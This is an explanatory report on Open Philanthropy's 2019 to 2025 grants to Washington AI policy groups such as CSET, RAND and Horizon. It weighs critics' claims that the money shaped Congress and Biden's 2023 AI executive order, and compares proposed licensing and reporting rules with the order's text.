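# Open Philanthropy's Washington AI policy grantmaking and the criticism it drew, 2023 to 2024

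## What was Open Philanthropy, and which Washington AI policy groups did it fund?

Open Philanthropy was a grantmaking organisation in San Francisco that advised the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, on where to give their money. It took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, it has directed more than $4 billion in grants since 2014 to causes including global health, farm animal welfare, pandemic preparedness and AI safety.

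Roughly $200 million of that went to five organisations that work on AI policy in Washington: the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, the RAND Corporation, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Horizon Institute for Public Service and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Four are research organisations, and Horizon places technical experts in government offices and think tanks. In 2023 and 2024, critics alleged that these grants had let a funder's views steer public policy.

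Good Ventures, a private foundation, held the money for Open Philanthropy's grants. It has no full-time staff and pays out grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Tuna and Moskovitz founded it in 2011, according to the OECD's *Development Co-operation Profiles*, and it later created Open Philanthropy with GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Good Ventures held $7.9 billion in assets in June 2024, according to tax data in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*.

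Usually, therefore, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy investigated a possible recipient, Open Philanthropy recommended a sum, and Good Ventures paid it. Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation*, its tax return for July 2022 to June 2023, lists Tuna and Moskovitz as each working one unpaid hour a week. Those hours cover only Good Ventures, but they suggest that most of the scrutiny happened inside Open Philanthropy. Other donors could pay instead. Karnofsky (2018), in *Update on Partnerships with External Donors*, wrote that Open Philanthropy hoped to advise many of them in the long run, though Tuna and Moskovitz were still its primary funders.

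Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Many of its members prioritize catastrophic risks from AI, meaning deaths or loss of human control on a very large scale. Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, described Open Philanthropy as closely aligned with the movement, and the tax return supports this description. In a single year, Good Ventures paid $4.9 million towards an Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund and $1 million for videos on effective altruist topics, and it also funded offices and community-building projects. Its other grants paid for malnutrition treatment in Africa, welfare reforms for farmed chickens and research on a syphilis vaccine. CSET, RAND, Horizon and CNAS together received about $59 million of the $321 million in grants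 Good Ventures paid that year, and around $11 million of their share appears to have gone to work on biological risks.

### Why the foundation paid for AI policy work

When Open Philanthropy launched CSET in January 2019, it explained its reasons in a public write-up of the grant, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It expected demands for government action to become more frequent if AI research kept up its pace. Such action could greatly change the benefits and risks of AI, depending on details that nobody could yet foresee. Open Philanthropy therefore thought good advice to policymakers was worth funding early.

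In the write-up, Open Philanthropy also endorsed *Technology Roulette*, a report by the former Navy secretary Richard Danzig, who argued that national security officials often confuse technological superiority with safety. He held that superiority does not prevent accidents or what he called emergent effects, which appear in a system as a whole but not in any single component. Open Philanthropy's examples of these effects were arms races and first strikes by states that fear losing their weapons. It hoped for a policy apparatus that took such dangers seriously.

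Under "risks and reservations," the foundation then wrote that it feared heavy government involvement in AI, especially regulation, might come too soon and do damage. This worry fits poorly with the later accusations. The foundation wrote that CSET, by drawing attention to AI and security, "could lead to premature regulatory attention and thus to harm." It made the grant anyway because it believed that CSET's leaders shared its caution.

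Luke Muehlhauser, the programme officer who investigated the CSET grant and led the foundation's AI governance work, gave a broader account of that work in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, while Joe Biden was president-elect. He placed the programme in the foundation's longtermist portfolio, its giving aimed at the long-run future. The programme focused on "transformative AI", which he defined as software with at least as profound an effect on the world's trajectory as the Industrial Revolution.

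Muehlhauser's opening example was the Nunn-Lugar Act, the 1991 law that paid for dismantling Soviet nuclear weapons. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had funded a task force on the subject. Its members briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar at a meeting arranged by Carnegie's president, and one of them, Ash Carter, then helped draft the bill. Muehlhauser cited the case only to show how much technology governance can achieve, and did not compare AI to unsecured warheads. Still, the example shows foundation-funded expertise leading to legislation, and he wrote openly that the programme supported "practice and influence" as well as research.

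The foundation was much less sure what it wanted the influence for. Muehlhauser wrote that for many policy goals, the staff could not tell whether success would help or hurt, a problem he called sign uncertainty. Tighter American and European regulation might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might raise it by favouring development in countries with lower safety standards. This uncertainty can sharply lower a grant's expected value. In his example, a $1 million grant has a 60 percent chance of doing nothing and a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit, so its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, at $25,000 a unit. If half of the "nothing" cases instead did 100 units of harm (an invented figure for illustration), the expected value would drop to 40 − 30 = 10 units, and each unit would cost $100,000.

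For that reason Muehlhauser favoured spending that looked useful however the policy questions were resolved: research into which goals were worth pursuing, training and career support, and advice to governments. He also funded advocacy for a few goals the staff had come to trust, such as better methods of assuring that advanced AI systems work as intended. He said he had no concrete list of goals because the staff's expectations were still changing. Grantees did not have to care about transformative AI, provided their work seemed likely to improve the outcome. These texts show that the foundation did not launch CSET to win a particular law, but they cannot show what it wanted by 2023, when Congress was debating a licensing regime for advanced AI and the foundation's spokesman was disputing that such rules would favour the leading companies.

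### The five groups

CSET formed around Jason Matheny, who had worked for years in global health and co-founded the nonprofit New Harvest before he became director of IARPA, the research organisation of the US intelligence agencies. Open Philanthropy valued his combination of credibility in national security circles, unusual attention to the risks of new technologies, and what it saw as a broadly shared interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. Most of his founding team came from government, defence or academic posts, including a former senior CIA officer and a former chief judge of a military appeals court. One member, Helen Toner, had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy.

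Matheny later left for the Biden White House, where he oversaw policy on technology and national security, and then became president of RAND, a much older research organisation that works largely for government clients. Politico reported that in September 2023 he also joined a trust connected with the governance of the AI company Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND began in April 2023, and its stated reason was again Matheny. Good Ventures' notice of the first gift, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, cites his record at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House.

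Horizon also came out of CSET. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot had a doctorate in political science and had done a few months of contract work at OpenAI when he joined the team that launched CSET, where he studied the AI workforce and helped with hiring. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that people with technical knowledge but no policy experience kept applying, that hiring them was risky, and that he knew of few programmes to send them to. Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate a fellowship on trial, because Zwetsloot had no legal entity and no experience running a nonprofit.

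The programme began as the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship. Open Philanthropy wrote that it wanted people with an interest or expertise in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology who were considering careers in US policy. Of the fifteen fellows in the 2022 cohort, two went to the Senate, three to federal agencies and ten to think tanks and other nonprofits, including CSET. Horizon then became a separate nonprofit and took over the programme.

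CNAS, a defence think tank, had a longer and more ordinary relationship with the foundation. It began with small grants for specific projects and grew into three-year funding for AI policy. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that studies AI standards, international governance and "compute governance" (policy on the chips and data centres that AI needs), received its first listed grant in January 2024. The grant came from Good Ventures and paid for salaries and running costs.

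### The grants

The table is based on public notices from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, with three exceptions. The larger Horizon grant appears in Good Ventures' tax return, the date and original amount of RAND's biosecurity gift come from Politico, and the RAND gift of September 2025 appears in Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026).

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose | Form | Source |
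|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55,000,000 over five years | Launch of the centre | Start-up grant | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8,000,000 | Running the centre | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38,920,000 over three years | Running the centre, AI and security above all | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| CNAS | Undated | $24,350 | Exploring possible AI governance projects | Planning grant | Open Philanthropy |
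| CNAS | Undated | $101,187 over 18 months | International working group on military AI | Project grant | Open Philanthropy |
| CNAS | October 2020 | $116,744 | Paul Scharre's work on AI and security | Project grant | Open Philanthropy |
| CNAS | July 2022 | $5,149,398 over three years | AI policy and governance | Programme grant | Good Ventures |
| CNAS | After July 2022 | $8,324,325 over three years | Renewal of the same work | Programme grant | Good Ventures |
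| Fellows and hosts (later Horizon's programme) | January 2022 | $2,869,940 | 2022 fellowship cohort | Payments to fellows and hosts, and programme costs | Open Philanthropy |
| Horizon | Year to June 2023 | $11,837,990 | Running the institute | General support | Good Ventures |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5,500,000 | Policy training, research fund | Gift at Matheny's discretion | Good Ventures |
| RAND | May 2023 | $10,000,000, later listed as $14,000,000 | Biosecurity | Gift at Matheny's discretion | Politico, Open Philanthropy |
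| RAND | October 2023 | $10,500,000 | Training, graduate school, China centre, research fund | Gift at Matheny's discretion | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | 2024 | $2,500,000 | Policy training, research fund | Gift at Matheny's discretion | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | 2024 | $5,000,000 | Several technology initiatives | Gift at Matheny's discretion | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | After July 2024 | $6,000,000 | Technology and Security Policy Center | Gift at Matheny's discretion | Open Philanthropy |
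| RAND | May 2025 | $2,500,000 | Training, graduate school, China centre, research fund | Gift at Matheny's discretion | Good Ventures |
| RAND | September 2025 | $10,000,000 | AI evaluation and testing | Gift | Longterm Wiki |
| IAPS | January 2024 | $3,011,895 | Salaries and running costs | General support | Good Ventures |
| IAPS | April 2024 | $828,049 | Salaries and running costs | Operating support | Open Philanthropy |
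| IAPS | April 2025 | $11,510,081 over two years | Running the institute | General support | Good Ventures |

Published totals differ, mostly for mundane reasons. For CSET, Politico reported $55 million at the start and another $42 million in 2021, a total of $97 million. The three grants in the table add up to $101.92 million, which is the better-documented figure. Politico's figure omits the $8 million grant of January 2021 and overstates the August grant by about $3 million. The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, also reported the $42 million. It called the award CSET's third round of funding and put the centre's total from all donors at over $100 million. The extra $3 million may come from counting a smaller grant, or the foundation may have later revised the amount.

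These records are often revised. An earlier version of the notice for CNAS's July 2022 grant listed the amount as $4,816,710, and Good Ventures raised it to $5,149,398 in April 2024.

The most defensible estimate of RAND's 2023 total from Open Philanthropy is about $26 million. This includes $16 million from two gifts filed under AI risk and a biosecurity gift originally put at $10 million. Using the later figure of $14 million for the biosecurity gift raises the total to $30 million. Politico's "more than $15 million" covers only the April and May gifts. Good Ventures reported four payments to RAND in the year to June 2023, of $5.5 million, $10 million, $10.5 million and $666,667, for a total of $26.67 million. The $10.5 million payment matches the amount of a gift that Open Philanthropy dates to October 2023. If they are the same gift, as this suggests, RAND had the money at least three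 months before the official award date.

The $2.9 million that many accounts describe as funding for Horizon went to individual fellows, some of their host organisations and the costs of the programme run under Open Philanthropy's own name. Horizon's start-up money was the later $11.8 million. When Politico asked in October 2023 how much the foundation had spent on Horizon fellows since the first grant, its spokesman Mike Levine declined to give a figure and called the number "in flux".

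### What each form of grant left to the funder

A project grant pays for a defined piece of work. In 2014 Good Ventures gave RAND $103,000 for a report on the options for legalising marijuana in Vermont. State law set the report's subject, and it was due in January 2015. Open Philanthropy's write-up, *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont*, named the lead researcher and discussed the report's likely contents. The funder of such a grant chooses the question but not the findings. The early CNAS grants were also for defined projects, while the larger ones restricted the money to a field without specifying any output.

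General support funds an organisation's work as a whole. The recipient chooses its topics and staff, while the funder decides whom to back and whether to renew. In 2019 Open Philanthropy warned that it would have to reconsider its support for CSET if Matheny left. Dewey Murdick was running the centre by the time The Hoya covered the 2021 award, but the foundation had still renewed its support on a large scale. Murdick told the paper that the new money gave his staff more freedom to find the problems that mattered most to people in Washington.

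Open Philanthropy left the allocation of the RAND gifts to one person, Matheny. He divided the October 2023 gift among a policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a new centre for China studies and a research fund. Politico noted his discretion over the earlier gifts, but it misread the notice of the April gift, describing it as money to research existential risk from AI. That money went to training and to research on emerging technology more broadly, although the foundation listed it under the budget heading "Potential risks from advanced AI".

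Formally, the foundation had less say over RAND's AI money than over a report on marijuana. Its influence came from the choice of Matheny, whose outlook it had known since at least 2019, and from the timing of the payments. CSET could plan on five years of money from the outset, while RAND received its gifts one at a time, so the foundation could stop after any of them.

The recipients say that funders do not shape their findings. CSET told Politico that it kept "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations, and RAND pointed to strict guidelines against influence by any funder. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon's fundraising policy bars money from donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes. Good Ventures answered "No" on its tax return when asked whether it had paid to influence legislation, but that answer covers only lobbying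 as tax law defines it, which excludes much research, training and briefing. None of these assurances addresses funders' power to decide which people and institutions receive money.

### How much of each budget

That power is greatest where a group has few other donors, and CSET is the clearest example. Politico described it as funded almost entirely by Open Philanthropy. The grant figures support this description. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $101.92 million, and The Hoya put the center's total funding at just over $100 million in 2021. The Hoya named two other contributors, the Hewlett Foundation and the Public Interest Technology University Network, whose share must have been small.

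By contrast, even $26 million was a minor part of RAND's yearly revenue, which is in the hundreds of millions of dollars, although it may have been a large part of what Matheny could spend without a client's commission. CNAS received about $1.5 million from Good Ventures in the year to June 2023 and told Politico that it accepts money from a broad range of sources. The grants to IAPS total $15.35 million and covered salaries and operations. This suggests that IAPS relied heavily on the foundation, but does not show what percentage of its funding the foundation provided.

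Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of nonprofit tax filings, lists Horizon's revenue in 2022, its first year, as $11,937,990. This is exactly the sum of the Good Ventures grant and $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, so the new institute apparently had no other income that year. It still held $11.8 million in assets at the end of 2022, enough to cover its $4.2 million in expenses in 2023, when critics first took notice of it.

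Horizon's funding after that is harder to trace. Grantable lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable in 2024, when Horizon's revenue was $13.1 million. Both organizations pass on gifts from donors they do not have to name. Grantable also lists $6.5 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for 2022, which is inconsistent with Horizon's reported revenue for that year. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that Horizon now had to raise money from a wide range of sources, and some small foundations are named as donors. The filings do not show whether the large anonymous gifts came from new supporters or from people close to the original one.

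## How much did the funded groups shape legislation and Biden's AI order?

RAND researchers contributed to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and Horizon fellows worked for the senators leading work on AI legislation. It is much harder to show that either group changed what the government did, and harder still to attribute any change to Open Philanthropy's money.

### Horizon fellows in Congress

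In 2023 Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation. Each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed with Josh Hawley requiring companies to have a licence to work on advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

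The fellows' role in drafting legislation is less clear. Politico wrote that fellows "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills". It cited an Open Philanthropy web page that listed drafting legislation among a fellow's likely tasks, and photographs showing two fellows from the offices of Senators Rounds and Heinrich at a closed Senate forum on AI. This evidence makes it plausible that fellows helped draft bills, but it does not connect any fellow to a particular provision.

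The offices gave varying accounts of their fellows' work. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan, only that the senator made his own decisions. Heinrich's office said his fellow always worked under senior staff. Young's fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking" and spent more time on a biotechnology commission, and the Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act. Rounds's office did not reply.

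Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the programme did not pursue particular policy goals or direct fellows to particular offices. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, that they and the host offices then choose each other, and that Horizon pays for a year or two of work that the fellow and host decide on. Most fellows earn a base salary of $105,000. Some of their work had little to do with catastrophic risk. One fellow, for example, helped run a federal programme that gave out free Covid tests and masks.

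Horizon and Open Philanthropy also said that they did not screen applicants for beliefs about long-term AI risk. The early recruitment documents fit that statement poorly. In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider people who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts", though it also welcomed ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. In a call for applicants, Open Philanthropy had more bluntly listed "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's priorities" among the main things it would look for. In a discussion of Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, staff quoted a question from the application form about how applicants' interests and plans aligned with the foundation's goals.

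Agreeing with the foundation's priorities clearly helped applicants while the programme carried the foundation's name. These documents contain no evidence that the programme rejected people for doubting that AI could cause extinction. By October 2023, the August 2022 wording no longer appeared on Horizon's page about the fellowship.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, or draft bills from which their backers might gain. He exaggerated in calling the fellows staff inserted by the AI industry, since a foundation paid them and their link to industry was the foundation's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. But his objection would apply even without those ties, because a foundation with views on AI policy has an interest in the subject even if it earns nothing from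 it.

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where fellows came from. He thought that paying them through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies. This charge is weak for the first cohort, because Open Philanthropy published the fellows' names and hosts, including Heinrich's office. But someone meeting Heinrich's fellow would have had to know to look for that information.

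Zwetsloot and Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, pointed out that other groups also paid for congressional technology fellows, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which placed six AI fellows in Senate offices in October 2023. In *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, Bordelon (2023) reported for Politico that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 percent of the money. The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. AAAS said that the companies had no say over who was chosen or where they went. Horizon gave the scheme $150,000, and Heinrich and Rounds each took an AAAS fellow in addition to their Horizon fellow. Stretton also objected to this arrangement, comparing it to banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee.

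TechCongress, the other comparison, began with money from the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. It now refuses corporate money and takes no more than a quarter of its budget from any one funder, according to TechCongress' *About Us*. Its funders include the Ford Foundation, the Knight Foundation ($2.5 million) and the Packard Foundation ($450,000 in 2023 and again in 2026). Its founder, Travis Moore, told Bordelon that he is wary of applicants who want to work only on AI. Horizon was more exposed to a single funder's priorities because it began with almost all its money from one foundation and recruited mainly for AI and biotechnology. The AAAS scheme had the more obvious commercial conflict of interest.

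Congress had its own reasons for accepting such help. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Bordelon that offices were badly short of money and staff, especially for work on technology. According to Moore, two-thirds of TechCongress fellows wanted to keep working in Congress, but fewer than a third could.

The clearest evidence of Horizon fellows' policy work concerns chip exports and dates from after the 2023 controversy. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* cites Horizon's profiles of two fellows. One worked on "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other researched such controls at the Commerce Department bureau that runs them. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had a fellow in his office before he introduced the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill to give American buyers priority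 for advanced chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had shaped the bill. The Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It also noted that some fellows had published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI.

### RAND and the executive order

RAND researchers approached policymakers with specific proposals. On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, an information scientist who had worked with Matheny in the Biden White House, emailed a detailed plan for AI licensing to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. Alstott wrote that he had already shared the plan with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet.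 RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email to Politico and said Alstott had wanted privacy because the plan was not final.

Open Philanthropy made its first gift to RAND in the same month. But work on the plan had probably begun before the money arrived, because the plan was detailed and had reached 40 staffers by 19 April. Matheny also argued openly for licensing, before the House Science Committee and in *The Washington Post*.

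In September Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee. The testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), made six recommendations without using the word "licence", but one came close to licensing. It proposed an independent assessment of the most advanced models, similar to the federal review of rocket launches, after which models found insufficiently safe "could be held" until their developers fixed the problems. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", but Congress passed no licensing law.

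Biden signed the order six weeks later. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had played a key part in it. In a letter to Matheny, Senator Ted Cruz summarised the report as saying that Alstott and colleagues gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked especially on section 4, which deals with safety and security (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

RAND's own descriptions have varied:

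| Date | Speaker | Account of RAND's part |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Matheny, at an internal meeting | RAND's analyses "informed" export controls and an executive action due the next week |
| December 2023 | A spokesperson, as Cruz summarises the reply | RAND gave initial recommendations for some provisions |
| September 2025 | A spokesperson, to Fox News | Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but researchers gave expertise and analysis when policymakers asked |

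The first remark comes from the Washington Examiner and the last from Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*. All three accounts could be true if Matheny left the writing to his staff. Cruz wrote that Matheny had openly admitted RAND helped with the drafting, but the remark quoted by the Examiner does not go that far. The dispute is over whether RAND supplied draft text or only recommendations, and only the documents it sent could settle that.

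Some RAND employees feared that the organisation was being used to put effective altruist ideas into policy. Politico obtained audio of a staff meeting about RAND's AI work, and Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, interviewed Bordelon about it. As Bordelon understood it, Open Philanthropy often attached few conditions beyond naming a field, and he did not allege that it dictated findings. He argued that so much money for one set of questions made other experts reluctant to criticise that focus on the record. RAND said the money did not affect its recommendations.

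### The proposals beside the order

Cruz also claimed that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations. That claim can be checked against the order's text, and so can a list from inside Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser's *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023). Muehlhauser had earlier been unsure which policy goals would help, but by 17 April 2023, two days before Alstott's email, he was tentatively recommending licences for large computing clusters and for developing frontier models, the most capable general models of their time. He wrote that the list was his own opinion and not the foundation's, that none of the ideas were original to him, and that experts had begun to draft details for most of them.

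The table groups both lists by subject and sets them beside section 4, as printed in the Federal Register (2023).

| Subject | Alstott's recommendations | Muehlhauser's ideas | Section 4 of the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing clusters | Report clusters of over 10,000 advanced chips, secure them and identify customers doing very large computations | Track advanced chips and license large clusters | Owners report large clusters; Commerce proposes rules on foreign cloud customers; no licence |
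| Frontier model development | No separate proposal | Track and license it | Companies report training above 10^26 operations; no licence |
| Model security | Require safeguards against theft and leaks above 10^26 operations | Require especially strict protection | Companies report the safeguards they use |
| Testing | Independent assessment, with power to hold back unsafe models | Strict testing, partly by an independent auditor | Companies report test results; a federal agency writes guidelines |
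| Sharing safety problems | Legal safe harbour for sharing them | Antitrust safe harbour; mandatory incident reports | Neither |
| Gene synthesis customers | Require sellers to know their customers | No proposal | A framework encourages customer screening |
| Synthetic DNA orders | Require screening above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | No proposal | The same framework, with no set length |
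| Research | No proposal | Fund work on alignment, interpretability, evaluation and information security | Energy Department builds evaluation tools |
| Other controls | No proposal | Export controls on models, security features on chips, developer liability, emergency shutdown | None of these |

Cruz's claim is wrong. The order contains no safe harbour in section 4, and it gives no independent assessor the power to hold back a model. Alstott wanted mandatory security, but the order only required companies to describe the security they had. His gene synthesis proposals did somewhat better, because the order required agencies that fund life-science research to make their grantees buy from suppliers that follow the screening framework. That would put pressure on sellers without binding all of them.

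The reporting requirements are the closest match. Alstott suggested that his security rule apply at 10^26 operations of total training computation, and the order used the same threshold for its reports. He described this as several times more than any earlier system had used, so the rule would at first have applied only to future models. The thresholds for computing clusters differ. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision then common in training. Ten thousand of them reach roughly 10^19, a tenth of the order's threshold of 10^20, so the White House chose a much looser rule for clusters than Alstott had suggested.

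The order adopted less of Muehlhauser's list. It included the reporting parts of his ideas on clusters, models, security and testing, and a little of his research agenda, but neither of his proposed licences. Their omission may be weak evidence of what officials wanted, because a president would probably need Congress to create a licensing regime.

Even an exact match would not prove that one text influenced the other. Alstott and Muehlhauser drew on ideas already circulating among AI policy experts, and White House staff could have done the same. The order was only six weeks away, so Alstott could also have picked up the 10^26 figure from officials who had already settled on it. Section 4 also covers critical infrastructure, labels for AI-generated content and security reviews of federal data, none of which appears on either list. The reported drafts are better evidence of RAND's influence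 than the resemblance is, and no comparable evidence connects Muehlhauser's list to the order.

RAND's influence also can't simply be attributed to Open Philanthropy. Matheny and Alstott had both held White House posts on technology and national security before Open Philanthropy gave RAND any money for AI, so officials had reason to consult them anyway. The gifts may have paid for more staff and analysis, but nothing published shows which provisions would have been different without the money.

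President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds some similar tasks in Trump's 2026 order, which expands voluntary oversight of advanced models but, like Biden's, does not require licensing. The overlap suggests that at least some of these ideas had support well beyond Open Philanthropy's grantees.

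### Federal posts and research money

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970 lets a federal agency borrow specialists from universities, state and local governments and eligible nonprofits. An IPA assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it for two more. The specialist can stay on the home institution's payroll, and the agency repays all, some or none of the cost. During the assignment, the specialist must obey federal conflict-of-interest law.

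Politico and the Washington Examiner describe the Act as the basis for Horizon's placements in Congress as well, which seems too broad. The Act's list of eligible agencies covers the executive branch, the courts and bodies such as the Library of Congress, but does not name the offices of individual members of Congress. TechCongress refers instead to Congress's own ethics rules for fellowships.

The best-documented assignment is Ben Buchanan's. He directed a project on cybersecurity and AI at CSET. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act to show that Matheny brought him into the White House to work on AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it each month, so taxpayers bore the cost. This arrangement differs from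 the Horizon model, in which the nonprofit pays, and weakens any suggestion that Open Philanthropy paid for a White House official.

The records do show Matheny recruiting from CSET, the centre he had founded with Open Philanthropy's money. Buchanan then helped design restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and the Examiner stressed that Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep such controls. That later support is poor evidence that Anthropic or its investors had asked for the policy. Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's programme head, did not obviously support it either. He left chip export controls off his list in 2023 and wrote that they had "both pros and cons". The Examiner acknowledged that ties to CSET did not mean the centre's donors were dictating anyone's views. Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President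 Biden and the senior White House staff".

Groups that Open Philanthropy funded could also receive government money. On 14 December 2023 six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency setting up a new AI Safety Institute. NIST staff had told committee aides on 2 November that they planned to give research awards to two outside groups, with no apparent competition or public notice. NIST then did not mention the plans at a public session or at a later briefing for congressional staff. The lawmakers objected to this secrecy and to the quality of AI safety research. They wrote that the field's findings were often "self-referential" and lacked revision in response to expert criticism, as Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* reported.

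The letter did not name either group. In a footnote, the lawmakers cited a RAND report on AI and biosecurity as an example of work without academic peer review. The claim that RAND was an intended recipient comes from Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, which relied on an unnamed AI researcher and an unnamed policy professional at a large technology company. The committee chairman's spokesperson would neither confirm nor deny it, and RAND did not answer Politico's questions. NIST said it was exploring a competitive process and that "no determinations have been made". It remains unclear whether RAND ever received an award.

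## Who called this capture of AI policy, and do their arguments hold?

The people who alleged capture disagreed about how Open Philanthropy's money was affecting regulation. Some academics thought it was drawing Congress away from strict rules for the AI already in use, while free-market writers and Republican senators thought it was bringing in too many rules. Both groups could be partly right, since a funder can promote one kind of regulation and distract from another.

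### Did catastrophic risk crowd out present harms?

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, wanted lawmakers to deal with biased systems, misinformation, threats to copyright and loss of privacy. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* quotes her as saying that a focus on existential dangers would lead to "fundamentally inappropriate" policies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued that Congress gives technology so little time that it may act on AI once and then stop paying attention. If so, existential risks and the problems Raji listed would compete for a single bill. He also called the catastrophic scenarios "speculative science fiction", but his argument about attention would hold even if they were realistic.

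Raji also thought effective altruists were far better funded and coordinated than the loose alliance of groups on her side. In September 2023 Public Citizen, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups in that alliance had held a briefing on AI and civil rights on Capitol Hill, which Senator Cory Booker attended.

The funding figures support this criticism. In the Techdirt essay *2023*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt put effective altruist funding for work on existential risk from AI at half a billion dollars since 2014, mainly from Open Philanthropy. Her total left out work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and the labour market. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) cites $336 million from Open Philanthropy for AI safety research as a sign of where resources go. But neither figure measures influence in Washington, because much safety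 research is technical and takes up none of Congress's time.

RAND's spokesman replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. CSET pointed out that some of its researchers emphasised real-world harms. Neither reply answers Venkatasubramanian's point, which was about the attention of Congress, not of think tanks.

Arnold and Toner (2024) gave a better answer in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*. They proposed measures that would serve both camps: more technical staff in government, better measurement of AI systems, outside audits, a public system for tracking incidents, disclosure by developers and clear liability for damage. An auditor can check a model for bias and for help with weapons, so one law could address both. Arnold and Toner both worked at CSET and so had an interest in the dispute, but they conceded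 that many people who fear catastrophe treat existing harms as trivial by comparison.

Biden's executive order is a fair test of the claim, and present harms take up a large part of it. Besides the safety and security provisions in section 4, it has sections on workers, civil rights, consumers and patients, and privacy. Biden told the Justice Department to report on AI in criminal justice, the Labor Department to write guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in hiring, and housing officials to write guidance on discrimination in tenant screening. In *My chat (+transcript) with tech policy analyst Adam Thierer on regulating AI*, from May 2024, Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute think tank, complained to Pethokoukis that the order was all about "algorithmic fairness". He exaggerated, but his complaint is evidence that the order was not devoted to extinction risk.

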